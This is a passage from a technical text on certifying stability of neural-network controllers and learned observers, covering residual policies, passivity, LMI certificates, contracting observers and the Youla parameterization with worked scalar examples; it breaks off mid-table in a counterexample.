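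The small-gain theorem does not apply here, because the plant alone is not contracting and has no finite gain. One remedy is to stabilize the plant with a simple *base controller* and let the network add a correction, which is called a *residual policy* in reinforcement learning. With u = −0.7y + π(y), the network π acts on the stable system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + π, whose gain is 2. The network's bound must therefore be below 0.5, so the total feedback can have any slope k between 0.2 and 1.2, which is half the stable range.

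A better base controller recovers the rest of the stable range. With u = −1.2y + π(y), the system is x(t+1) = π, whose gain is 1, so the network's bound can approach 1 and k can take any value between 0.2 and 2.2. For the original plant, the base controller −8y allows slopes from −2 to 18. Each base controller is in the middle of its stable range, so the symmetric limit on the correction covers it exactly.

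Larger plants seldom have such a convenient centre. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues say that small-gain certificates for residual policies are generally conservative, and that residual reinforcement learning usually does not enforce stability.

### Passivity instead of gain

A designer who knows the sign of the plant's response can use passivity. For two runs of the scalar plant from the same state,

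ΣΔu·Δy ≥ −(1/18)Σ|Δu|².

This is the small shortfall from passivity found earlier, and the policy can make up for it. Write u = −w, where w is the network's output, and require

ΣΔw·Δy ≥ ρΣ|Δw|² with ρ above 1/18.

Revay and colleagues call this property incremental strict output passivity, and their parameterization can build it into a REN.

Since Δw = −Δu, adding the two inequalities cancels their left sides and leaves (ρ − 1/18)Σ|Δu|² ≤ 0, with a constant in place of the zero if the runs start from different states. The input differences therefore have a finite sum of squares and must converge to zero. If the plant is contracting, the state differences also converge to zero.

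For a memoryless policy with one input, the slope of w must stay between 0 and 1/ρ. Any policy, linear or nonlinear, that keeps this slope between 0 and a value just below 18 therefore passes, including u = −17y. But the proof now depends on the sign, so it does not cover the earlier case of the reversed motor.

Passivity suits mechanical systems, many of which are passive from force to velocity because they cannot return more energy than they have received or stored. Revay and colleagues note that robot controllers often use passivity to keep contact with the physical environment stable.

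### Filters around the network

A third approach keeps the gain test but makes it depend on frequency. Revay and colleagues place stable linear filters before and after a gain-bounded network, so that its sensitivity is high at some frequencies and low at others. The filter after the network is the inverse of a stable filter W₁ and the one before it is W₂, which gives the combined system the bound

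‖W₁Δy‖ ≤ γ‖W₂Δu‖,

where u and y are the input and output of that combined system.

In the scalar loop, one filter is enough. Let the network receive

f(t) = (y(t) − 0.8y(t−1))/1.8

instead of y(t). This filter reduces a constant measurement to a ninth of its size and leaves the size of an alternating one unchanged. From the plant's equation, f(t) = u(t−1)/18, so the plant and filter together have a gain of 1/18 at every frequency. The network's own bound can now approach 18.

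The complete policy can then respond to alternating measurements with a sensitivity of almost 18, but its sensitivity to constant ones still cannot exceed 2. Filters redistribute sensitivity across frequencies, but the product of the policy's and plant's gains must be below 1 at each frequency, so they cannot certify u = −17y. They help most when the plant has a high gain in a narrow band, such as a resonance, and the policy can work with a low gain there. A cart-pole experiment described later uses this method.

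### One inequality for the plant and all its neurons

Certificates based on gain or passivity describe the plant and the policy separately, each by a single property. A more precise certificate uses the plant's equations and the network's weights together. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, derive one for a linear plant and a trained feedforward policy.

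They compare a run with the equilibrium instead of with any other run. Let Δ stand for the deviation from equilibrium. A neuron with input v and output w satisfies a *sector condition*, which has the same form as the slope condition for local Lipschitz bounds but only requires the neuron's graph to lie between two lines of slope α and β through the equilibrium point. Take V = ΔxᵀPΔx and require

V(t+1) − V(t) + 2Σλᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

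for all deviations that are not all zero, with one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. The sum is never negative in the real network, so V must decrease. The weights are known, so the requirement is an LMI in P and the multipliers.

For tanh and relu, the sector that holds for all inputs runs from slope 0 to slope 1. This sector is too wide to certify a loop with an unstable plant, because at slope 0 the neurons do not respond, so the test must also cover the plant without feedback. Yin and colleagues therefore restrict the neurons' inputs to intervals on which the sector is narrower. They choose an interval for the first layer's inputs and propagate it through the remaining layers.

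The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u = −tanh(x) shows the effect. For x between −4 and 4, tanh(x)/x lies between about 0.25 and 1, so the state shrinks by at least 5 per cent per step. The test works on any interval up to almost ±5. Beyond that, the factor of 1.2 adds more than 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the state's magnitude at each step, and the controller subtracts at most 1. Here the certified interval is the true *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the plant reaches its equilibrium.

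With several states, the certified region is an ellipsoid, the set where V ≤ 1. A second LMI keeps this ellipsoid inside the region where the assumed intervals hold. Since V decreases, the state cannot leave the ellipsoid. Wider intervals leave more room for the ellipsoid but loosen the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths.

The certificate guarantees convergence to one equilibrium, which is weaker than contraction. Applying the slope condition to differences between any two runs would give contraction, but over a smaller region. In the tanh example, the slope of tanh falls below 0.2 at about x = ±1.44, so a contraction proof with a fixed distance measure only holds up to there, instead of up to ±5.

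### Saturation and model error

The same inequality can cover imperfect motors and models. A motor with torque limit u_max outputs the commanded torque up to that limit, and outputs the limit for any larger command. If the intervals bound the command's magnitude by ū, and ū is greater than u_max, the motor's output is between u_max/ū and 1 times the command. Yin and colleagues add this sector condition to the LMI with its own multiplier, as if the motor were another neuron.

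To account for model error, the plant is modelled as a known linear part and an unknown part that turns a signal p into a signal q. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) restricts how q can relate to p. If the unknown part has a gain of at most 0.1, for example, then Σ(0.01|p|² − |q|²) ≥ 0. The constraint is added to the LMI in the same way as the sector conditions, and the certificate holds for every unknown part that satisfies it. Other IQCs describe time delays or nonlinearities that are known but hard to analyse.

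Yin and colleagues used this method in 2020 on a simulated pendulum with a rod of 0.5 metres, a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a torque limit of 0.7 newton-metres. The controller was a policy with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. They treated θ − sin θ, the nonlinear part of gravity's effect at angle θ, as the unknown part. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), this part lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087. The certified ellipsoid stays within this range of angles, although the motor is strong enough to hold the rod still at up to about 72 degrees.

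Their other example was a car that follows the edge of its lane at 28 metres per second, again with a 64-neuron controller. The steering saturated at 30 degrees and had an unknown error with a gain of at most 0.1. Sector conditions alone certified an ellipsoid with det(P⁻¹) of 3.2 × 10⁵. Yin and colleagues then added *off-by-one* constraints, which use the slope limits to relate a neuron's behaviour at successive time steps, and det(P⁻¹) rose to 1.1 × 10⁶. Volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large. The widest first-layer interval for which the LMI had a solution also grew, from ±0.67 to ±1.4. But the added constraints require one extra state per neuron in the analysis, which makes P a much larger matrix.

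A certificate holds only if the unknown part stays within its assumed limits. If the motor's strength in the stable scalar plant can be wrong by up to 10 per cent, static feedback u = −ky is certifiably stable for k between about −1.8 and 16.4. A policy with k = 16 passes, but if the real motor is 15 per cent too strong, the loop becomes x(t+1) = −1.04x(t) and diverges. The LMI does not detect this because it covers only errors of up to 10 per cent. With k = 5, the loop would remain stable until the motor reached 3.6 times its assumed strength. Outside the assumed set, the theorem implies neither stability nor instability. Solving the LMI again with larger errors shows how much margin the policy has.

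The limits usually come from data, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that estimates of model error depend on assumptions too. They warn, for example, that Bayesian regression is overconfident if the chosen family of functions does not fit the plant.

### Training under the constraint

As with stable linear models, training turns the weights into unknowns that multiply P. For a static linear policy, a change of variables removes the product. With u = −kx and the unstable scalar plant, stability requires p(1.2 − k)² < p for some positive p. Set q = 1/p and l = kq. The condition now says that the matrix with rows

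(q, 1.2q − l) and (1.2q − l, q)

is positive definite, which is linear in q and l. It holds exactly when l lies between 0.2q and 2.2q, which gives back the range of k from 0.2 to 2.2.

A recurrent policy needs more work because its neurons and hidden state also enter the condition. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, first shift each activation by its average slope, so that the sector from 0 to 1 becomes one from −1/2 to 1/2, which they rescale to run from −1 to 1. This is the same centring that made the base controller −1.2y so effective. They then use Q = P⁻¹ as the unknown and replace the remaining inverse, Q⁻¹, with a linear lower bound,

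Q⁻¹ ≥ 2P̄ − P̄QP̄,

where P̄ is the value of P from the previous training step. They treat the multipliers in the same way. The result is an LMI in the weights, Q and the inverse multipliers.

The weights that satisfy this condition form a convex set inside the non-convex set of stabilizing weights. Training alternates between a gradient step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a semidefinite program, which finds the nearest point in the convex set. The new P becomes the next P̄, so the convex set changes with the policy. The lower bound is exact when P = P̄, so the current policy always belongs to the next set and the program always has a solution.

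In 2021, Gu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks, including control of a cart-pole, a two-link pendulum and the frequency of a 39-node power grid. The policies had 16 states and 16 neurons on at least five of the tasks, and received only partial measurements, such as positions without velocities. All the trajectories shown for their method converged. With ordinary training, all trajectories converged only on lane-keeping, where the car is stable without control.

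The projected policies often earned a high reward after the first few steps. Part of this advantage probably comes from the plant model, which the projection uses and ordinary reinforcement learning does not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stability constraint. Only one of the six tasks had a nonlinear plant, again a pendulum. Its sector condition holds for angles up to 1.4 radians, but the theorem has no counterpart to the second LMI that keeps the state within such a range, so the certificate covers only runs that stay there. For both pendulum tasks, Gu and colleagues set the guaranteed decay factor to 1, which rules out unlimited growth but does not by itself prove convergence. For the cart-pole they used 0.98, which halves the bound on the state about every 34 steps.

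*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) extends synthesis to RENs, whose neurons can depend on one another within a time step. It divides P and its inverse into blocks for the plant and the policy, then uses those blocks in a change of variables taken from linear control. The change of variables is invertible when the policy has as many states as the plant.

Stability alone does not limit the effect of disturbances. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) require the closed loop to be *dissipative*, meaning that some stored quantity grows no faster than a chosen quadratic function of the disturbance d and the output e. Setting this function to zero gives stability. The functions for a gain bound and for passivity are the same as those for incremental IQCs, but here they apply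 to single runs rather than pairs, so they yield finite-gain stability but not contraction.

Their method covers uncertain and nonlinear plants, maximizes reward subject to a hard dissipativity constraint, and doesn't need a stabilizing base controller. They demonstrated it in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a flexible rod on a cart. Training can use rewards from a simulator more detailed than the model in the LMI. This is convenient for flexible structures, but the certificate applies to the simulator only if the assumed uncertainty covers the difference between the simulator and the model.

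### After, during or before training

Certifying a finished policy, as Yin and colleagues do, allows any training method and requires an LMI solver only at the end. If the LMI has no solution, the policy may still be stable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The designer then has to loosen the demands, refine the constraints or train again without much guidance. The policy may also have been unstable throughout training, which matters if it learns on real hardware.

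Projection keeps every policy inside the certified set if the model is right, but the solver must run after each gradient step. According to Gu and colleagues, the number of variables grows with the square of the number of states and neurons, and solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of variables. Doubling the network's size therefore multiplies the time by about 64. Going from their 32 states and neurons to the 225 of the RENs in the F-16 benchmark would multiply it by more than 100,000. The solver is not needed after training. Junnarkar and colleagues also cite an alternative to projection, which is to add a penalty near the edge of the permitted set.

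A direct parameterization would need neither a solver nor a penalty, but the construction that makes a REN contracting does not carry over to the joint LMI. That construction computes all the system's coefficients from an arbitrary positive definite matrix. In a closed loop, some of those coefficients belong to the plant, and an arbitrary matrix would generally give them the wrong values, such as 0.9 where the real plant has 1.2. Junnarkar and colleagues also see the fixed plant parameters as the reason methods for verifying a loop may not work for designing one.

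Gain and passivity conditions avoid this difficulty because they constrain the policy separately from the plant. For the stable scalar plant, a designer can set a REN's gain bound to 1.9 and train it by ordinary gradient descent, and the closed loop is certified stable at every training step. However, the bound prevents training from ever reaching a policy such as u = −8y, which would bring the state to zero in one time step.

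## Learned observers and estimators that forget their errors

The policy u = −8y works on the scalar plant because the measurement y is the whole state. Most sensors measure only part of the state, so the controller has to estimate the rest, such as the angular velocity of a pendulum whose only sensor measures the angle. An *observer* computes this estimate from the measurements and past control inputs. For linear plants with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter is a simple and optimal observer. Revay and colleagues point out that even getting the estimate to converge is not trivial for nonlinear plants.

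The simplest observer is a model that runs in parallel with the plant and receives the same control inputs. It works only if the effect of the plant's starting state fades over time. An error in the initial estimate shrinks by 20 per cent per step for x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t), but grows by 20 per cent per step for x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), so the observer for the second plant must also use measurements.

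### Correctness and contraction

Without disturbances, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) with measurement y = g(x, u), and the observer as x̂(t+1) = f_o(x̂(t), u(t), y(t)). The observer satisfies the *correctness condition* if

f_o(x, u, g(x, u)) = f(x, u) for all x and u.

This means that if an estimate equals the true state now, it will also equal the true state one step later. The true trajectory is therefore one of the observer's solutions. If the observer is also contracting, all its solutions for the same u and y converge to one another, so every estimate converges to the true state, however large its initial error.

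Manchester (2017) first proposed this approach, for polynomial models, in *Contracting Nonlinear Observers*. In that paper, the correctness condition is a linear constraint on the unknown functions and contraction has a convex sufficient condition, so a solver can impose both at once.

No design method can produce an observer that is both correct and contracting for every plant. Suppose a cart has only a speed sensor. Two runs that start a metre apart with the same speed and inputs produce identical measurements and stay a metre apart forever. A correct observer would have both runs among its solutions, but a contracting one would make them converge. An observer can therefore be both correct and contracting only if any two plant runs with the same inputs and measurements converge to each other.

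### Learning an observer from single steps

A contracting REN satisfies the second condition for every parameter value, so only correctness has to be learned. Revay and colleagues do this with ordinary supervised learning. They sample states and inputs, use the plant model to compute the measurement and next state for each sample, and train f_o to predict that next state. Each sample covers a single step, so training does not require simulating the observer over time. The finished observer does not use the plant model, so that model can be too slow to run in real time, as finite-element models often are.

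The trained network will satisfy the correctness condition only approximately. Let ρ be the largest distance between f_o(x, u, g(x, u)) and f(x, u), and suppose the observer shrinks distances, measured with the matrix P, by a factor α per step. Without noise, the estimation error then eventually stays below

2ρ/(1 − α²) · √(p_max/p_min),

where p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. For ρ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and p_max/p_min = 4, this is 0.21. As with a REN's solver errors, the errors of successive steps accumulate, here to about 0.1, and converting from the distance defined by P to ordinary distance can double this.

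Correctness errors matter only at states the plant visits, so a bad initial estimate does no lasting harm even if it lies far outside the training data. But ρ is a maximum, while training minimizes an average over samples, so a low training loss does not establish the bound unless the samples are dense enough to rule out larger errors between them.

Sensor noise adds a further error, which depends on how strongly the observer relies on the measurements. For the stable scalar plant, the observer

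x̂(t+1) = (0.8 − L)x̂(t) + Ly(t) + 0.1u(t)

is correct for every L. With L = 0 it makes no use of the sensor, and its error shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. With L = 0.5 the factor is 0.3, but sensor errors can now shift the estimate by up to 0.71 times their size, just as they shifted the state in the loop with u = −5x.

### The classical alternative

The last example is a *Luenberger observer*, the standard design. It adds a correction to the model's prediction:

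x̂(t+1) = f(x̂, u) + L·(y − g(x̂, u)).

The term in brackets is the innovation, which Youla controllers also use as their input. It is zero when the estimate is right, so the observer is correct for any gain L, including one that depends on x̂. The difficult part is choosing L so that the estimate converges from every starting point.

For the plant x(t+1) = 2 sin x(t) with y = x, the Luenberger observer's slope with respect to x̂ is 2cos x̂ − L. This slope varies over a range of width 4, so no constant L can keep it between −1 and 1, as contraction requires. The observer x̂(t+1) = 2 sin y(t) is correct and eliminates its initial error in one step. A learned f_o can take this form because it isn't restricted to a prediction plus a constant gain times the innovation.

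A learned contracting observer always converges, unlike a Luenberger observer, which is correct by design but may diverge. However, the learned observer's estimate may be slightly wrong. Even if training goes badly, two copies started from different states will converge to the same estimate, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### One sensor for 51 states

In 2021, Revay and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reaction–diffusion process, a kind of model used for combustion and bioreactors. The state is a profile ξ(z, t) over positions z from 0 to 1, which follows

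∂ξ/∂t = ∂²ξ/∂z² + ½ξ(1 − ξ)(ξ − ½).

The observer receives the input, which is the value at the two ends, and one measurement from the middle. Revay and colleagues divided the profile into 51 states and simulated 100,000 steps with a randomly drifting boundary value. They trained an acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons to predict the next profile.

In the test, the true profile started at 1 and the estimate at 0. The estimation error quickly fell towards zero, and the observer kept tracking the profile. A parallel simulation that also started at 0 but did not use the measurement did not converge to the true profile. Revay and colleagues take this as a sign that the plant is not contracting.

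As printed, the equation should instead give a contracting plant, so a parallel simulation should eventually converge. Diffusion shrinks the difference between two solutions with the same boundary values at a rate of at least π² ≈ 9.9. The reaction term has a slope of at most 1/8, which also bounds how fast it can amplify the difference. Either the simulated plant differed from the printed equation, or the run was too short. On this grid, the largest stable time step is about 0.0002, at which the difference can take about 350 steps to halve. The example does show that one measurement greatly speeds up convergence, but it is weaker evidence that the method works on unstable plants.

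ρ is hard to certify because a grid with ten values for each of the 51 states would have 10⁵¹ points, and the training data cover only profiles that occurred in one long simulation.

This is also the state-estimation task on which R2DNs outperformed RENs in the comparison by Barbara and colleagues.

### Observers with their own coordinates

In a REN observer of this kind, the internal state is the estimate, and a single P must measure distance everywhere. A change of coordinates can relax this restriction. Yi, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Reduced-Order Nonlinear Observers via Contraction Analysis and Convex Optimization*, search for the new coordinates and the observer's dynamics in them together. Treating the two as separate unknowns makes the search convex but requires an extra correctness condition that links them.

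A *Kazantzis–Kravaris–Luenberger (KKL) observer* feeds the measurements into a stable system with a latent state, which a decoder converts into an estimate of the plant's state. Performance depends heavily on the latent dynamics, which designers often choose by rules of thumb. In *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026), Galimberti, Peralez and colleagues instead learn these dynamics with networks that are contracting by construction. They also derive a condition under which the observer behaves locally like a minimum-energy estimator, which selects the trajectory that explains the measurements with the smallest disturbances. The observer performed well in simulations with noise in both the state and the measurements.

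*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) extends KKL theory from linear to contracting nonlinear latent dynamics, with a single tunable gain. The error that can remain under bounded sensor noise and the required decoder size both scale with powers of that gain. On a real pose-estimation task, a provably contracting model outperformed a baseline and trained more stably. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have no stability constraint, also became contracting during training. This suggests that contraction suits the task, but without a constraint it isn't guaranteed to emerge in every training run.

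### Designing the observer and controller separately

A loop can be unstable even when its state estimate converges, because the controller acts on the estimate while it is still wrong. For linear plants, the *separation principle* guarantees a stable loop when a stabilizing state feedback is combined with a converging observer, even if the two are designed independently. Nonlinear plants have no general equivalent. Earlier results for them mostly rely on high-gain observers that are much faster than the plant. Such observers can cause large transient peaks and, in some cases, drive the state to infinity in finite time.

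In April 2026, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* gave a version that does not need a fast observer. It covers a continuous-time plant ẋ = f(x, u) with measurement y = g(x), a controller u = K(x̂) and an observer f_o, under four conditions:

- If the controller knew the true state, the loop ẋ = f(x, K(x)) would be contracting with rate c_K, and so would have a unique equilibrium x*.
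- K has a Lipschitz bound ℓ_K, and f has a Lipschitz bound ℓ_u with respect to u.
- The observer satisfies the correctness condition f_o(x, u, g(x)) = f(x, u).
- The observer is contracting with rate c_O for all inputs and measurements.

The proof has two steps. First, the true state and the estimate are both solutions of the observer with the same inputs, so the estimation error decays at least as fast as e^(−c_O t). Second, using x̂ instead of x disturbs the ideal loop by at most ℓ_uℓ_K|x̂ − x|. A contracting loop recovers from a decaying disturbance, which gives

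|x(t) − x*| ≤ e^(−c_K t)|x(0) − x*| + ℓ_uℓ_K|x̂(0) − x(0)|·β(t),

where β(t) = (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O), or te^(−ct) if both rates equal c. The state therefore converges to x* exponentially from every starting point, and the slower of the two rates determines how fast.

The one-neuron plant ẋ = −x + relu(2x + u) with y = x is unstable without control. The controller u = −2x̂ would cancel the neuron's feedback if the estimate were exact, leaving ẋ = −x. Adding 2(y − x̂) inside the observer's neuron does the same for the observer. Both rates are then 1, with ℓ_u = 1 and ℓ_K = 2. If the plant starts at its equilibrium and the initial estimate is off by 1, the state moves away by at most 2te^(−t). This bound peaks at 0.74 at t = 1 and then decays to zero.

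The second term of the bound depends on the initial estimation error, even when two closed-loop runs start very close together. The theorem therefore proves exponential stability of one equilibrium, but not contraction of the whole loop. Unlike the small-gain theorem, it applies to unstable plants.

For plants modelled as firing-rate networks, two separate LMIs find the controller and observer gains. The two-tank simulation used gains designed this way. Certifying everything as one large firing-rate network is harder. That network can pass the same contraction test only if each part passes it alone or with static feedback from its own output, and finding that feedback is a non-convex problem.

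A learned observer does not satisfy the third condition exactly. The paper's robustness result covers a related case, where the controller and observer use a slightly wrong plant parameter. The same argument works when the correctness error, measured as a rate of change, is at most ρ. The estimation error then eventually falls to at most ρ/c_O, and the distance to the equilibrium to at most ℓ_uℓ_Kρ/(c_Kc_O). In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.01, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.02, respectively. A similar result holds in discrete time, where RENs operate.

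### Inferring what a robot is carrying

Some quantities a controller needs are not part of the plant's state. When a robot arm picks up an unknown object, the object's mass changes the torque that every movement requires. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, November 2026) uses a REN to infer such changes. The REN reads joint positions, joint velocities and the gap between the actual torques and those that a nominal robot model predicts. From these it computes a *context*, a vector of ten numbers. A second network uses the context to correct the nominal model. *Model predictive control* then repeatedly plans a short movement with the corrected model and applies the first torque of the plan.

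The context has no known true value, so there is no correctness condition. Contraction makes the effect of the encoder's starting state fade, but it does not limit how much measurement errors change the context. For example, the encoder s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + 100y(t) halves the effect of its starting state at every step but can amplify a constant sensor error by up to 200 times.

Schulze and colleagues therefore also give the REN an incremental gain bound of 0.5 and place two identical low-pass filters in front of it. If Δh is the change in the measurement history, with each channel divided by its standard deviation in training, the change in the context satisfies

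‖Δz‖ ≤ 0.5‖WΔh‖,

where W stands for the two filters. With their 2 Hz filters and 50 measurements per second, this limits the long-run sensitivity to 0.5 for very slow errors, 0.07 at 5 Hz and 0.02 at 10 Hz. The filters also delay useful information. After a sudden change in the measurements, it takes 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, for 90 per cent of the change to reach the REN.

The REN was compared with an LSTM behind the same filters. In 600 simulated runs per controller with unfamiliar loads of up to 4 kilograms, the median position error was 0.066 radians with the nominal model, 0.029 with the REN and 0.018 with the LSTM. However, the REN predicted the missing torque more accurately and moved the arm more smoothly than the LSTM. With loads of 5 to 8 kilograms, heavier than any in training, the REN and LSTM had almost equal position errors.

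Schulze and colleagues had a real Franka Panda arm pick up and put down a 3-kilogram dumbbell and then a 2-kilogram one. In some runs, they added 5 Hz and 10 Hz oscillations to the encoder's torque readings. The table gives averages over the seven joints, and lower is better in every column.

| Encoder | Position error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Torque prediction error (Nm) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
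|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.033 | 0.048 | 2.97 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| REN | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, disturbed | 0.018 | 0.317 | 4.00 | 13.78 |
| REN, disturbed | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

The disturbance made the arm shake violently with the LSTM but had little effect with the REN. Acceleration was eight times as high with the LSTM. The LSTM still had the lower position error, so the REN's smoother motion came with some loss of tracking accuracy. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as in contraction and gain, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

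The certificate covers only the context. Extending it to the predicted torques requires a Lipschitz bound on the second network. Training did not enforce such a bound, and Schulze and colleagues only estimated one from sampled data. They also state that their bounds do not establish closed-loop stability, because the bounds compare predictions along a fixed movement, whereas on the robot a changed context changes the movement and therefore the next measurements.

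## Controllers that stabilize for every parameter value

A gain bound on the REN could not certify the robot arm's closed loop, because the REN's output affected its own later inputs. The *Youla parameterization* instead feeds the network the difference between each measurement and an observer's prediction of it. With an accurate model of a linear plant, this difference does not depend on the network's output, so adding the network creates no new feedback loop. Any stable network then leaves the closed loop stable, and training can try every parameter value.

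According to Barbara and colleagues, Youla and Kučera were the first, in the 1970s, to describe all linear controllers that stabilize a linear plant. The idea has since reappeared under several names, including internal model control and disturbance feedback.

### One time step, signal by signal

Like a residual policy, the construction adds a learned correction to a base controller that stabilizes the plant. If the plant is stable on its own, the base controller can be zero. At each time step:

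1. The observer predicts the measurement ŷ from its state estimate x̂.
2. Subtracting the prediction from the actual measurement gives the innovation ỹ = y − ŷ.
3. The Youla parameter Q, a stable system with its own memory, turns the innovations so far into a correction ũ.
4. The plant receives u = û + ũ, where û is the base controller's output. The observer receives the same u.

The observer has to receive the correction too. Take the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with y = x and the observer

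x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.7(y(t) − x̂(t)).

Suppose the state is 1 and the estimate is 0. With u = 0, the next state is 1.2 and the next estimate is 0.7. With u = 10, they are 11.2 and 10.7. The innovation is 0.5 in both cases, because the correction moves the state and the estimate equally.

Q may also receive known signals, such as a reference to follow. Without these signals, it reacts only to disturbances, model errors and a wrong initial estimate, while the base controller handles everything the observer predicted.

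### The linear case

For a general linear plant, let w be a disturbance and v the sensor noise:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t).

The observer is x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + Lỹ(t) with ỹ = y − Cx̂, and the controller is u = −Kx̂ + ũ. The designer chooses K and L so that A − BK and A − LC are stable. Subtracting the observer from the plant gives the estimation error x̃ = x − x̂:

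x̃(t+1) = (A − LC)x̃(t) + w(t) − Lv(t), ỹ(t) = Cx̃(t) + v(t).

The control input has cancelled, so the innovation depends only on w, v and the initial error. The plant itself obeys

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + BKx̃(t) + Bũ(t) + w(t).

The signals therefore run in one direction, from disturbances to innovation to correction to plant. Wang and colleagues write the whole response as

z = T₀d + T₁Q(T₂d),

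where d collects the disturbances, z collects the state and control input, and T₀, T₁ and T₂ are stable linear systems. A chain of contracting and Lipschitz systems is itself contracting and Lipschitz. The closed loop thus has both properties for every contracting and Lipschitz Q, however large its gain.

The converse also holds. Let π be any controller, linear or not, that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz. Since y = Cx̂ + ỹ, one can run π together with the observer and use only the innovations as input:

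x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + Lỹ(t), u = π(Cx̂ + ỹ).

These are the equations of the original closed loop, with x renamed x̂, Lỹ as the disturbance and ỹ as the sensor noise. That loop is contracting and Lipschitz for all disturbances, including these, so the map from ỹ to u + Kx̂ is a valid Q. Using this Q in the Youla construction reproduces π exactly. The construction contains all the controllers with the required property and no others.

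A REN supplies the Q. Every value of its free parameters gives a valid Q, and therefore a stabilizing controller. RENs are universal approximators, so the combined *Youla-REN* can approximate any of these controllers.

The construction includes u = −8y for the plant x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u(t), which the small-gain test excluded. The base controller can be zero and the observer a parallel model, x̂(t+1) = 0.8x̂(t) + 0.1u(t). The matching Youla parameter is

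ũ(t) = −8ỹ(t) + 6.4ỹ(t−1).

If the state starts at x = 1 and the estimate at x̂ = 0, the first correction is −8, which takes the state to 0 and the estimate to −0.8. The next innovation is 0.8, so the next correction is −6.4 + 6.4 = 0 and the plant stays at rest. This Q has a gain of 14.4 and a memory of one step, so ordinary gradient descent on a REN with no prescribed gain could find it.

### Nonlinear plants with a full measurement, or a weaker goal

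The cancellation also works for a nonlinear plant x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t) if the sensors measure the whole state without noise and the model is exact. The observer can then predict each state from the last measurement, x̂(t+1) = f(y(t), u(t)), and the innovation is simply the latest disturbance:

ỹ(t+1) = x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t)) = w(t).

For this setting, Barbara and colleagues assume a base controller that is a Lipschitz function of the state and makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. With such a controller, the construction again produces all contracting and Lipschitz closed loops and no others. For the plant x(t+1) = 2 sin x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the base controller −2 sin y reduces the loop to x(t+1) = ũ(t) + w(t). Choosing Q then amounts to choosing how the state responds to past disturbances.

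When the sensors do not measure every state, the same "all and no others" result holds for finite-gain stability, under these assumptions:

- the loop with the base controller is finite-gain stable;
- the observer is contracting and Lipschitz, and satisfies the correctness condition, so that a perfect estimate stays perfect without disturbances;
- the functions involved are piecewise differentiable and the output maps are Lipschitz.

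The innovation may now depend on the correction, but the observer limits how large it can become. Correctness makes the true trajectory a solution of the observer's equations apart from an error caused by w and v. If the observer contracts at rate α with overshoot β and has Lipschitz bound γₒ, the estimation error satisfies

|x̃(t)| ≤ βαᵗ|x̃(0)| + β√(γₒ² + 1)/(1 − α) · max|d|.

The right side does not depend on ũ, so bounded disturbances produce bounded innovations. A finite-gain Q maps these innovations to bounded corrections, and the base loop maps the corrections to bounded states.

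The converse also requires the base controller to be finite-gain stable. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the controller's inputs include the total control signal u as well as y. For example, consider x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with K = L = 1.2. Substituting the controller's own output for u gives x̂(t+1) = −1.2x̂(t) + 1.2y(t), which is unstable as a map from y alone. With u as a separate input, the same controller is x̂(t+1) = u(t) + 1.2y(t), which is stable because its next state doesn't depend on its current one.

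### A loop with two answers to the same disturbance

One might expect contraction to survive in the same way. Barbara and colleagues show by counterexample that it does not. Their plant, without its reference input, is

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t).

It is contracting without control, so the base controller is zero. The observer is a parallel model, x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t), which is correct and contracting. The Youla parameter has no memory and a Lipschitz bound of 5:

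u = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0).

Each part has the required properties. Suppose an unknown disturbance w = 2 acts at every step, and the plant and observer start at (0, −1) in one run and at (−1, 0) in another.

| Step | Plant, first run | Innovation, first run | Plant, second run | Innovation, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −2.75 | 1.25 | −6.75 | 3.25 |
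| 3 | −0.38 | 1.38 | −8.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −2.19 | 1.31 | 6.19 | 1.81 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 1.34 | −1.47 | 2.91 |
| 6 | −1.73 | 1.33 | −9.30 | 0.55 |
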